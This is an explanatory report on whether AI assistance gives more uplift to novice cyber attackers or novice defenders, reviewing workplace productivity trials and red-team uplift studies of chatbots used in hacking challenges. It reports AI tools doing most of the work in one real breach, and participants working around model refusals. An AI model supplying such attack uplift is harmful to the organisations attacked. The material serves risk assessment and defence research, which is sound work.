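# Does AI Assistance Help Novice Attackers or Novice Defenders More?

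## What would it mean for AI to help one side's novices more?

Computer security means protecting computers, networks and data from people who want to steal from them, spy on them or shut them down. Attackers and defenders both now use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which explain technical matters, write code and, in newer versions, operate other software. Studies of ordinary office work have often found that such tools improve the results of weaker workers more than those of stronger ones. That finding is harder to apply to security, because beginners who want to break into a company can use the same tools as beginners whose job is to protect it.

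A novice is a person with little or no security training. Researchers set different cutoffs, so novices may be members of the public in one study and computer science students in another.

### Who the novices are

The best-known novice attackers are "script kiddies", a mocking name from the late 1980s for people who run attack programs written by others. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) counts most of them among the "thrill seekers", who hack out of curiosity or for entertainment. Others want money or have a political cause. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), sorts attackers into three bands. The lowest, with "novice cyber skills", contains opportunistic criminals, hacktivists and the less skilled hackers for hire.

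*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) notes that novice attackers, or "script kiddies," could not exploit even publicly known flaws unless a better programmer had prepared the malicious code. That dependence has weakened. In *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported that a beginner breached 14 companies while AI tools did most of the work.

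Among novice defenders, the closest to a professional is the junior analyst in a security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. A bank's SOC might notice an employee's account logging in from two continents within an hour, and lock it. Junior analysts do a lot of triage, which means sorting alerts by whether they need further work. An analyst might close an alert about a traveling salesman's late-night login, but pass it to a senior colleague if the same account then copied the whole customer database.

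Entry-level security jobs have become scarcer, at least in Britain. According to the UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025*, the share of security job advertisements open to people with less than a year's experience fell from 25% in 2022 to 17% in 2024. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) raises the concern that AI is automating the routine tasks that have traditionally trained junior staff.

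Most novice defenders probably don't work in a security operations centre. They are general IT administrators who handle security in between setting up laptops and resetting passwords, or they own a shop or run a charity that has no security staff. The UK government survey found a "basic skills gap" at 49% of businesses and 59% of charities, with trouble in tasks such as setting up a firewall or detecting malicious software. An earlier edition, *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2024*, explains that the term means the employees responsible for security lack confidence in basic tasks, and it put the figure for businesses at 44%, or about 637,000. The country's entire security workforce is about 143,000 people, far too few to give each of these businesses a professional, so an AI tool that closed even part of the skills gap would matter a lot.

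The two groups also work under different conditions. Lohn collects nine existing arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's. Attackers choose whom to strike and when, and need only one success. Defenders can arrange and observe their own networks, and an intruder may have to get through several layers of defense. The attacker's freedom to choose seems especially important for novices. An untrained attacker who fails against one firm can move on to a weaker one, while an administrator has to protect whatever systems the employer owns.

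### How researchers measure the help

Uplift is how much access to AI improves a person's results compared with those of similar people without it. The cleanest way to measure it is a randomized controlled trial, which assigns AI access at random so that researchers can attribute any difference in results to the tool rather than, say, to the greater motivation of people who chose to use it. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports such a trial, run at the research organization RAND. On its easiest attack exercise, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher for novices with AI than for novices without it. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 10% to 28%, for example, is 18 points even though the rate nearly triples.

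A skill tier is a band of ability within one side. The RAND trial, for example, separated novices from "technical" participants and compared the uplift in each group. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) applies a similar idea to tasks, from apprentice level (less than a year of experience) to expert level (typically more than ten years). Skill compression means that weaker performers close in on stronger ones when both use AI.

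The tests come mainly in two forms, capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs) and attack chains. In a CTF, solving a security puzzle reveals a hidden string of text, the flag. A contestant who gets into a practice server might find the flag in a file there and submit it for points. An attack chain is the longer sequence of steps an attacker must complete to reach a goal. A criminal who wants to hold a hospital's records to ransom has to pick the hospital, get into one of its machines, reach the machines that hold the records and lock them, and a failure at any step ends the attempt. Chains are hard for beginners because the risk of failure compounds with each step. Someone with a 50% chance of success at each of four independent steps completes the whole chain only once in sixteen tries on average.

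Uplift also depends on the kind of AI the novice has. A chat assistant answers questions while the person carries out the steps. An administrator might paste in a puzzling error message, read the explanation and then change the setting by hand. How much this helps still depends heavily on what the person understands. An agent runs tools and carries out many steps itself, so the same administrator could ask it to find out why a server keeps crashing and come back to a finished repair. Uplift can then come close to the agent's own ability, since the person may contribute little beyond the request and may learn nothing. Two studies can therefore measure the same gain even if the novices in one became better informed and those in the other did almost none of the work.

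Refusals, overreliance and ceiling effects can also distort the figures. A refusal occurs when a model declines a request it classifies as harmful, and half of the RAND participants with AI access encountered at least one. Refusals presumably hold back attackers more than defenders, though a defender who asks about malicious code may run into them too. Overreliance means accepting an AI's mistake that the person would have caught alone, as when an analyst closes an alert about a suspicious email only because the assistant labeled it harmless. A ceiling effect occurs when the measured gain is small because performance was already near the top of the scale. A group that scores 95% without AI cannot improve by more than five percentage points, even with an excellent tool.

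### Three questions that people run together

"Does AI help novice attackers or novice defenders more?" can mean at least three things:

- **Test gains:** Which side's novices improve more on a test of their work?
- **Catching up:** Do novices get closer to the experts on their own side?
- **Successful attacks:** Do successful attacks become more common or less common?

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose researchers test how often attackers get into a system and how often defenders catch intruders already inside, and obtain these results.

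| Group | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice attackers who get in | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Expert attackers who get in | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Intruders whom novice defenders catch | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Intruders whom expert defenders catch | 85% | 90% | 5 points |

AI helps novice defenders more if we measure the gain in test points, since they improve by 30 points and novice attackers by 10. In relative terms, the attackers gain slightly more, because they doubled their rate while the defenders multiplied theirs by 1.75. AI also helps novice defenders catch up with experts, narrowing the gap from 45 points to 20, partly because the experts had little room left to improve. Among attackers, the gap grows from 50 points to 70 because the novices improve less than the experts do.

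If novice attackers targeted organizations that novices defend, an attack would succeed when the attacker got in and the defender missed it. Assuming the two events are independent, that would happen in 10% × 60% = 6% of attempts without AI and 20% × 30% = 6% with AI on both sides. The defenders' much larger gain on the test only cancels out the attackers' gain, because AI doubles the attackers' chance of getting in and halves the defenders' chance of missing them.

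AI may also change the number of attempts. If there were 10,000 attempts a year before AI, 600 succeeded. If AI makes attacking so much easier that there are now 20,000, then 1,200 succeed, twice as many as before, even though the defenders gained three times as many points as the attackers. If only half of the defenders use the AI, the average chance of missing an intruder is 45%, the success rate per attempt rises from 6% to 9%, and 1,800 of the 20,000 attempts succeed.

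Both of these assumptions have some basis. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that a shortage of trained attackers, not of vulnerable companies, has kept the number of attacks down. Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, reports that the criminals behind the 2016 breach of the ride-hailing company Uber held more than 100,000 working stolen logins and had used almost none of them when they were arrested. One case cannot establish how general the shortage is, but it does show that attackers can have far more access than they have time to use. On uneven use by defenders, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025) gave only a "remote chance" that everyone would have access to AI for defense by 2027, and predicted a divide between systems that keep pace and a large proportion that do not.

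Writers on security often discuss the number of successful attacks in terms of the offense-defense balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent attacks. If a criminal can exploit a flaw within a day of its announcement and most firms need a month to fix it, the balance favors offense. Lohn shows that people have also used the phrase to mean the likelihood of conflict, the relative spending of the two sides, the amount of damage and the inconvenience of security measures, and he doubts that a single definition is feasible. The balance also covers experts and governments as well as novices, so a shift in it would not be enough to tell which side's novices had gained.

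One theoretical result bears directly on novices. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), as Murphy and Stone recount, studied what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. An increase tends to favor the attacker when investment is low, because the attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, but tends to favor the defender when investment is high, because the defender can then plausibly find every flaw. Organizations without security staff invest little, so if AI works like extra investment on both sides, it may leave them worse off at first, even while it benefits a well-staffed bank.

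### What evidence would settle each question

To find out whether AI helps novices catch up with experts, researchers need to compare people of several skill levels on the same side, with and without AI, on tasks hard enough that the experts do not reach the maximum score. Trials and competitions can provide this comparison, and some have.

Measuring the number of successful attacks requires records of real incidents, but a count of breaches is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts failed, how skilled the attackers were, whether they used AI and what defenses the victims had. Attackers do not disclose most of this, so researchers also build models of breaches that combine measured gains in skill with estimates of how many people attack and how often.

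Test gains are hard to compare between attackers and defenders, even though they look like the easiest of the three to measure. Thirty points on a triage test and ten on a break-in test measure different things. The best remedy would be a contest that randomly assigns people to attack or defend, and then, separately on each side, randomly assigns who gets AI. Every pairing would end in a breach or no breach, so the breach rate would give both sides a common unit. With the invented numbers above, 6% of attempts would succeed if neither side had AI, 12% if only the attackers had it, 3% if only the defenders had it and 6% if both did. AI would double the breach rate when only attackers had it and halve it when only defenders did, a tie that the separate test scores would not show.

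No published study appears to have done this with human novices as of early December 2026. RAND randomized AI access among attackers, and Microsoft has run randomized trials with novice defenders, but these were separate experiments with different tasks. Two other studies tested both roles, but with AI agents instead of people. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) set agents to attack and defend simultaneously in a live CTF. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), Heldt, Turk and colleagues had agents both exploit and repair software flaws. In five test environments built around flaws with no public solutions, average repair scores were higher than attack scores in two and lower in three. They use "help" to mean what the agents achieve on their own, not any improvement in a person, and they caution that the two roles have different criteria for success.

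In *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), 80 online workers from software and IT services each played 40 rounds of a network-defense game, but the attacker was automated and the workers chose which of two versions of the game to join. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) describes a student contest in which college teams defended networks against live human attackers, and one of the defending teams consisted entirely of AI agents. The contest did not assign AI access at random, and the students had won regional contests to qualify, so they were hardly novices.

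Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests of attacking ability alone leave out whatever uplift defenders get. They want future tests to include active defenders who can detect and respond to attacks, but warn that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results will depend on the defenders' skill.

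## Does AI help weaker workers more than stronger ones in ordinary jobs?

In most trials in ordinary workplaces, AI helped weaker workers more than stronger ones, but in a few the weaker workers gained nothing or ended up worse off. The type of task seems to explain much of the difference. The idea that AI helps beginners most comes from these trials, nearly all of which used chat assistants much weaker than today's models.

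### The early results

The best-known study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024), followed 5,172 customer support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small American businesses' technical questions by chat. Their employer, a large software company, introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, mainly in the fall and winter of 2020–21. The assistant suggested replies, which the workers could send, edit or ignore. Members of the same team got access at different times, so the researchers could compare workers who had the tool with colleagues who didn't have it yet.

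Access to the assistant raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by 15% on average. The bottom fifth of workers, ranked by speed, success rate and customer satisfaction before the tool arrived, solved 36% more problems per hour with it. The top fifth showed no significant change in problems solved per hour, and the quality of their work fell slightly. New hires who had the assistant from the start solved 2.5 problems per hour after two months, while workers without it took eight to ten months to reach that rate.

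*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, *Science*, 2023) reports an experiment in which 453 college-educated professionals did writing tasks, and a random half of them were given ChatGPT. With ChatGPT, average time fell by 40% and quality rose by 18%. The weaker writers gained most, which narrowed the gap between workers. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that most people with ChatGPT handed in its text unchanged or lightly edited. This helps to explain the narrower gap, because people who submit similar text get similar grades.

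The third early study, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first did a task without AI, then was randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short guide to using it. About half worked on 18 tasks that the researchers had chosen to suit the model, such as proposing a new shoe and writing its press release. Graders gave this work an average of 4.4 out of 10 without AI and 5.7 to 5.9 with it. In the 2023 version of the paper, consultants who had scored in the lower half on the first task improved by 43% with AI, and those in the upper half by 17%.

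These two percentages probably exaggerate the difference because of regression to the mean. They compare a consultant's score with AI to the same person's earlier score on another task. Some people land in the bottom half of any single test through bad luck and tend to do better next time with or without AI, while some in the top half tend to do worse. The 2026 journal version still reports that the lower half gained most, but its text no longer gives the two percentages. Regression to the mean is less of a concern in the support study, because output rose among weak, middling and strong workers alike after the assistant arrived, which regression to the mean would not produce.

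The consultants in the lower half were also far from novices. The firm hires about 1% of applicants, so the study compares very able people with extremely able people. It provides little evidence about how much AI would help a shopkeeper who has never configured a firewall.

### What later trials found

The later evidence mostly agrees, with some complications. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report a trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024 the company gave an AI assistant to a random half of 5,940 customer service workers, all with less than a year in the job. The effects by previous customer rating were:

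| Workers, by earlier rating | Estimated effect on rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | no significant change |
| Highest fifth | −0.28 |

The best workers' customers were also slightly more likely to come back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted a routine that had worked well. When the best workers used it, they spent more time away in other chats and took longer to reply to customers. This evidence is only suggestive, because the increase in time away was marginally significant.

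With the assistant, weaker workers' customers were happier but no less likely to return within three days with the same problem. The assistant sped up the diagnosis and improved the conversation, but it could not offer any remedy that company rules didn't already allow. Similarly, AI could make a junior security analyst's reports clearer without making the analyst any better at stopping intruders.

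There is also reason to doubt the size of the effect in the lowest fifth. Ratings among those who got the assistant rose by 0.80 points from one month to the next, almost exactly the estimated effect of 0.81. That would mean ratings hardly changed among similar workers without AI, which is surprising because people selected for a low score on a noisy measure tend to score higher the next time. Some of this regression to the mean may therefore remain in the estimate, and the gap between weaker and stronger workers may have narrowed by less than it suggests.

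In one experiment, AI also narrowed the gap between people with different levels of schooling. Cruces and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, some with an AI assistant and some without. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated one (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores are spread). With AI, the gap was 0.14, about a quarter as large. The participants weren't drawn from a single firm, so they varied more than colleagues who had passed the same job interview. This makes the result perhaps the closest in this section to the case of an untrained person facing a security problem.

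*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three company trials with a total of 4,867 developers. Those with a coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, although the estimate is imprecise. Less experienced developers used the assistant more and gained more from it.

Reviews only partly support the claim that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers. Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, pooled the early literature and estimated an average gain of 17%, with large differences between studies. *AI and jobs* concludes that less-skilled users gain most on well-defined tasks, while higher-skilled users tend to gain more as tasks become complex and open-ended. This distinction is important for security, which involves many tasks of both kinds.

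### When weaker performers fall further behind

The clearest contrary result comes from Kenya, where Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave some of 640 small-business owners an adviser powered by GPT-4 (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2024). On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. But according to the journal version, owners whose businesses had been doing poorly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have done more than 15% better.

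The researchers found no sign that the stronger owners asked better questions. Both groups asked similar things and received similar advice, but they seem to have differed in which advice they acted on. A struggling shopkeeper who reads that she could cut prices, advertise or extend her opening hours still has to know which of these her shop can afford.

The consulting study gives a similar reason for caution. The other half of the consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this problem so that GPT-4 would get it wrong unless the user noticed details in the interview notes that changed what the spreadsheet seemed to show. Consultants without AI got the right answer 84% of the time. Those with AI scored 19 percentage points lower on average, and those who also received the guide did worst, at 60%. Graders who did not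 know the correct answer still found the AI users' recommendations more coherent and persuasive, including the wrong ones.

The study used a single task, designed so that a 2023 model would fail it, and a current model might well solve it. The study doesn't report whether the weaker consultants suffered more than the stronger ones. It does show that trained people working in their own field can accept a fluent wrong answer, and beginners seem unlikely to be better at catching one.

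A third result is often cited in this debate but bears less directly on the question. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial by Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced programmers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%, even though the programmers believed it would speed them up.

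The trial had no beginners, so it cannot show that AI widens the gap between novices and experts. If anything, a tool that slows experts down while helping novices would narrow it. The slowdown may also be out of date. In a follow-up, METR (2026) found that programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers refused to join a study that would make them do some of their work without AI. It thinks experienced programmers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. The early finding that top performers gain nothing may therefore not hold as tools improve.

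Many newer coding tools are agents. In *Who the Agent Rewards*, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice reached verified success about 15% of the time, against 28% to 33% for intermediate and expert users. Experience therefore still matters when people use agents, but the analysis can't establish whether agents have widened or narrowed the gap, because it had no comparison group without the agent and users chose their own projects. A novice who could not have written a program at all gains a lot from a 15% chance of success, possibly more than an expert who could have written it unaided.

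### Why gaps narrow or widen

In the support study, AI narrowed the gap by passing on the habits of experts. This happened in four steps:

1. The developer trained the model on past conversations, labeled by how well they had gone, and gave extra weight to those of the best workers.
2. The model picked up patterns that the best workers may never have written down, such as when to ask another question before offering a solution.
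3. It suggested those patterns to everyone during live chats.
4. Weaker workers got something new, while the best workers mostly got their own methods back.

Several findings fit this account. Weaker workers began to write more like the stronger ones after the tool arrived. Those who followed its suggestions most closely at the start gained close to 25%, against 10% for those who followed them least, although the first group may have differed in other ways. The assistant saved the most time on moderately rare problems, which workers seldom see but which appear often enough in the training data. General-purpose models were trained on a lot of expert writing, including writing about security, so they can presumably pass on experts' habits without training on one firm's records.

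The same process stops working when someone has to judge the advice. A simple model shows why. Suppose AI gives the right answer on a share *p* of tasks, and users accept every right answer. When the answer is wrong, a user notices with probability *d* and then solves the task alone with probability *h*. The user's success rate is

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *h*.

In a hypothetical example, a novice solves 40% of tasks alone and notices 10% of the AI's mistakes, while an expert solves 80% and notices 70%.

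| | Novice succeeds | Expert succeeds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| AI right on 90% of tasks | 90% | 96% | 5 points |
| AI right on 50% of tasks | 52% | 78% | 26 points |
| AI right on 20% of tasks | 23% | 65% | 42 points |

With very reliable AI, the gap between the novice and the expert almost disappears, because both mostly hand in the AI's answer. When the AI is right half the time, the novice still gains, but the expert does slightly worse than before, much like the top support workers. With unreliable AI, both would do better alone, and the novice loses a larger share of his unaided performance because he cannot tell which answers to throw away.

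The model leaves out that people also have to decide what to ask for and act on the answer. In the education experiment's chat logs, less educated participants got substantial help from the AI, but more educated ones used it somewhat more effectively, which probably explains part of the gap that remained. In Kenya, the problem was choosing what to act on. An open-ended job involves many such choices, and mistakes can add up even if every answer is sensible.

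Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in which AI tended to help people more with creating content than with making decisions. In security, that would favor an attacker writing a convincing email over the person deciding whether it is genuine.

### Do people learn, or only lean on the tool?

A beginner who performs like an expert with AI may have learned something, or may be relying on the tool to do what they cannot. Researchers can tell which by testing the beginner without the tool.

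In the support study, technical failures sometimes made the assistant unavailable. During these outages, workers who had used it for some months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, and the advantage grew with the length of exposure. Only those who had followed its suggestions closely improved this way. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and they measure speed rather than whether the customer's problem was solved. Still, this is some evidence that people can learn by copying good advice and watching how customers respond.

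In the education experiment, participants completed a second part without AI after the main task, and their results still differed between education groups. AI had narrowed the gap in the work people produced much more than the gap in their unassisted ability. This shows that one assisted task did not replace years of schooling, but it does not prove that using AI made anyone less able.

In *Generative AI And The Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan tested learning more directly by randomly assigning people to study a technical subject with a language model or with traditional resources. The group with the model did better on average on the tasks that followed. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which people who followed GPS directions learned less about their surroundings than people who used a map, and Ni and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua in which workers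 made less effort as their AI tools got better. The effect on learning most likely depends on how people use the tool. They can learn from a suggestion by trying it and seeing what happens, but probably won't if they paste it in without reading it.

For attackers this may not matter much, since a criminal who breaks into a system with an AI agent's help has succeeded even if he understood nothing. Defenders have more to lose, because a company that relies on junior analysts who cannot work without AI is exposed whenever the tool fails or makes a mistake, and it may run short of senior analysts later.

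### What to look for in security tasks

Taken together, these studies suggest five conditions that predict which way a gap will move.

| Condition | Gap tends to narrow | Gap tends to widen |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | AI is usually right on this kind of task | AI is often wrong in ways that look right |
| Choice | Someone else has defined the task | The user must decide what to do and which advice to follow |
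| Feedback | A mistake shows up quickly | A mistake can stay hidden for months |
| What the weaker person lacks | Knowledge that the model has | Permission, equipment or local knowledge |
| Use | Weaker people use the tool at least as much | Mostly confident or skilled people use it |

Of these conditions, reliability has the best support, because the consulting study tested both kinds of task on people from the same firm. The evidence for the role of choice comes mainly from the Kenya study and from comparisons between studies. No trial described here deliberately varied the speed of feedback, so that row is an inference from the contrast between a support chat, where the customer answers within minutes, and a business decision that may take a season to show results. The evidence on use is mixed. Weaker workers at Alibaba turned to the assistant about twice as often as the best ones did,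 but Dell'Acqua and colleagues warn that when adoption is voluntary, early users tend to be more confident with technology.

The conditions don't all favor the same side in security. Feedback seems to favor novice attackers. Someone who tries a stolen password finds out at once if it works, while an analyst who wrongly closes an alert may hear nothing until the stolen data appears for sale. Novice defenders in a security operations center seem to have the advantage of fewer choices to make, because they take alerts from a queue and often have written procedures to follow, while an attacker has to pick a target and decide what to do after every setback. The owner of a small shop has neither a queue nor a procedure, so doesn't get this advantage. An AI agent that picks the next step itself would also remove much of the attacker's difficulty.

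## How much do chat assistants help novices carry out attacks?

Novices using the chat assistants of 2024 and 2025 tended to get further into an attack than without AI, but hardly any completed a difficult one. The evidence comes mainly from three fairly small experiments with human participants, and chance could explain most of the differences they found.

### The RAND trial

RAND's randomized controlled trial is the largest of the three. AISI commissioned it because researchers knew little about how the risk from AI varies with an attacker's skill, especially below expert level. From September 2025 to January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 people a range of hacking challenges, and about half of them could use AI.

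Sperisen and colleagues, who also worked on the trial, report that some participants in the technical tier had a background in cybersecurity. But the study was about lower-skilled attackers, so it can't show how much AI helps the best human hackers.

The models were among the strongest of their time and included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chat assistants, so they had to carry out every step themselves.

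The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The researchers measured whether participants completed three attack chains, how long they took, and how they did on the separate questions in each chain. Participants had eight hours for the harder challenges.

| Outcome | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on completing the easiest chain | +18 points | +5 points |
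| Speed with AI, among people who finished a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Completing the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |

Aguirre and colleagues call the apparent skill compression in the first two rows only "limited evidence" that novices gain more. Most of their estimates were not statistically significant, so differences of this size could plausibly have arisen by chance. If the four groups (novices and technical participants, with and without AI) were about equal in size, each had around 39 people. An 18-point gain would then mean about seven more novices finishing the chain, and a 5-point gain would mean about two more technical participants doing so.

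Even if novices really did gain more than technical participants, the difficulty of the tasks may be part of the reason. The easiest chain may have had a ceiling effect, leaving technical participants little room to improve. Almost everyone failed the harder chains, and this floor effect kept both tiers from showing much gain. Only the easiest chain was left for comparing the tiers, and a chain of medium difficulty might have given a different result.

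The speed figures are hard to interpret because they include only people who finished. If AI allowed some weaker novices to finish who would otherwise have failed, they were probably slow and would have lowered the AI group's average speed. The speedup for a typical novice could therefore be larger than 2.2 times. But the 2.2 estimate wasn't statistically significant either, so it could just as easily be too high.

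Technically able people almost never succeeded on the harder chains, even with a full working day and some of the best chatbots available in August 2025. This is probably the trial's most reliable result, since it doesn't depend on a small difference between groups.

### Getting started versus finishing

AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and the motivation to keep going. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, in which AI improves performance on every task in the chain.

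Someone who has never attempted an attack may not know what the standard tools are called or what a normal result looks like, and may give up within half an hour. If a chatbot explains the first error message, they may still be working hours later, even if the chatbot is not much use by then.

A hypothetical four-step attack shows why the kind of uplift AI provides matters. Suppose that without AI, 40% of novices complete the first step, and 70% of those who reach each later step complete it. Onboarding uplift raises only the first step's success rate, from 40% to 80%, while execution uplift raises the rate at every step by ten percentage points.

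| Out of 1,000 novices | Get through the first step | Finish the chain | Start but don't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 400 | 137 | 263 |
| Onboarding uplift only | 800 | 274 | 526 |
| Execution uplift only | 500 | 256 | 244 |

Both kinds of uplift roughly double the number of people who finish, so they would be hard to distinguish in a study that recorded only completions. But onboarding uplift also doubles the number who start but fail. A trial counts these people as failures, although in the real world they can try again.

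This is why onboarding could affect the number of attackers. If Murphy and Stone are right that trained attackers are scarce, any tool that brings in beginners is important, even if most of them are not very good. Aguirre and colleagues seem to share this concern. They recommend that AI developers avoid enabling new would-be attackers, and that companies keep fixing known flaws and prepare for more persistent attackers.

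Onboarding uplift helps much less on a hard chain. If only 10% of people got through each later step in the invented example, fewer than one novice in 1,000 would finish, with or without help on the first step. Execution uplift of ten points per step would raise that to four in 1,000, which is still tiny but several times as many. RAND's results fit the onboarding account fairly well, since participants gained on the easiest chain and almost all failed on the others. The onboarding account would also explain why technical participants gained less, since most of them presumably knew how to begin.

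We can't tell from the trial how much of the onboarding effect came from knowledge and how much from motivation. A follow-up could separate the two by giving every participant the answer to the first question. AI's advantage would disappear if it had helped only by supplying that answer, but some would remain if it had also made people more willing to persist.

Motivation is also the part least likely to carry over from a trial to real crime. Everyone in RAND's trial had already agreed to spend hours on hacking challenges, so it could not count people who would try hacking only with a chatbot's encouragement. Such people would make the real effect on the number of attackers larger than the trial suggests. On the other hand, a criminal who expects to make money might persist without encouragement from AI, while a bored participant loses little by giving up.

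### How much refusals got in the way

Half of the AI users ran into refusals, and 40% of those users needed three or more follow-ups. They made up a fifth of everyone with AI, or about 16 people. Aguirre and colleagues say the refusals made participants less efficient, so the speed gains would probably have been larger with models that refused less. It is less clear whether refusals prevented anyone from completing a chain.

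Refusals may have been a bigger obstacle for novices than for technical participants, who often know what to search for instead when the model doesn't answer. A novice may not know where else to look. If so, refusals at the start of an attack could be especially useful for keeping novices out, because the novices in this trial gained most at that stage.

Real attackers can also switch to a model with weaker safeguards or none. RAND's figures describe how much these particular models helped with their safeguards in place, and an equally capable model without safeguards would probably have helped more.

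### Smaller tasks and partial progress

A second trial gave novices easier tasks and found a clearer benefit. Che, Poveda and colleagues recruited 38 novices for *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a workshop paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference. The novices made 101 attempts at eight attack tasks. The researchers chose tasks that needed few resources and that a script kiddie might realistically try. Participants had code written by mid-2025 language models in some attempts and only the internet in others.

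Participants with the AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average. The code probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain, as the 95% confidence interval (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data) ran from 0.16 to 1.71 steps. The group with the code also completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

A second, less conclusive analysis estimated the effect on each task separately and combined the eight estimates into one figure, the chance that a randomly chosen participant with the code would do better than a randomly chosen one without it. A figure of 50% would mean the code made no difference. The estimate was 59%, with an interval from 46% to 72%, so the difference from 50% was not statistically significant.

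These two results are compatible. The 101 attempts averaged only about 13 per task, split between people with and without the code, so each of the eight estimates was very rough. Che and colleagues also attribute the uncertain result to the small number of tasks. But even if the 59% figure were exact, the effect would be modest, because the person without AI would still do better about four times in ten, leaving ties aside.

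The trial also provides some evidence of skill compression. Among participants who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. For example, if the best participants completed five steps and a weaker one completed two, closing 47% of the gap would raise the weaker participant to about 3.4 steps.

That figure may be too high. If the researchers ranked people by how well they did without the code, it may include some regression to the mean, as in the consulting study. The 60th percentile is also an unusual cutoff between weaker and stronger performers, and another might have given a different number. Because everyone in the trial was a novice, the trial can show whether weaker beginners caught up with stronger ones, but not whether either group got closer to professional hackers.

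The help in this trial took the form of code. Code may be especially useful to beginners, who would otherwise have to write it or find someone else's. But a chatbot can also explain what a result means and suggest what to do next, so the trial may not have measured some of the benefit of an ordinary chat assistant.

The two trials' results probably differ partly because they counted success differently. A novice who gets from the second step to the third has made progress in Che and colleagues' main analysis, but still counts as a failure in RAND's completion figures. Both trials are consistent with AI helping people get further without often helping them finish difficult tasks.

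### Meta's study of its own staff

An earlier experiment with a weaker model found no clear benefit. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Meta's language model Llama 3 405B helped 62 Meta employees break into practice computers. Thirty-one were experts in offensive security, which means attacking systems to test them. The other 31, the study's "novices", had technical backgrounds but no such expertise.

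The experiment had two one-hour stages. In the first, participants attacked a computer and could use a search engine but not the model. In the second, they attacked a different computer and could use both the search engine and the model. The researchers randomized which computer each person attacked first. Hack The Box, a hacking training service, rates both computers as "easy".

Each attack had four phases: finding out what was running on the computer, identifying a possible weakness, getting in, and taking full control. A reviewer checked participants' reports of which phases they had completed against records of what they had typed.

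| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in phases completed with AI | 22% more | 6% fewer |
| Average time saved per phase reached in both stages | 9 min 12 s | 1 min 44 s |
| Felt they learned faster with AI | 22 of 31 | 17 of 31 |
| Said AI reduced their mental effort | 22 of 31 | 13 of 31 |

The 22% improvement was small in absolute terms. Novices completed 32 of 124 possible phases without the model (26%) and 39 of 124 with it (31%), an average gain of less than a quarter of a phase per person. The difference was not statistically significant for either group, and no novice took full control of a computer in either stage.

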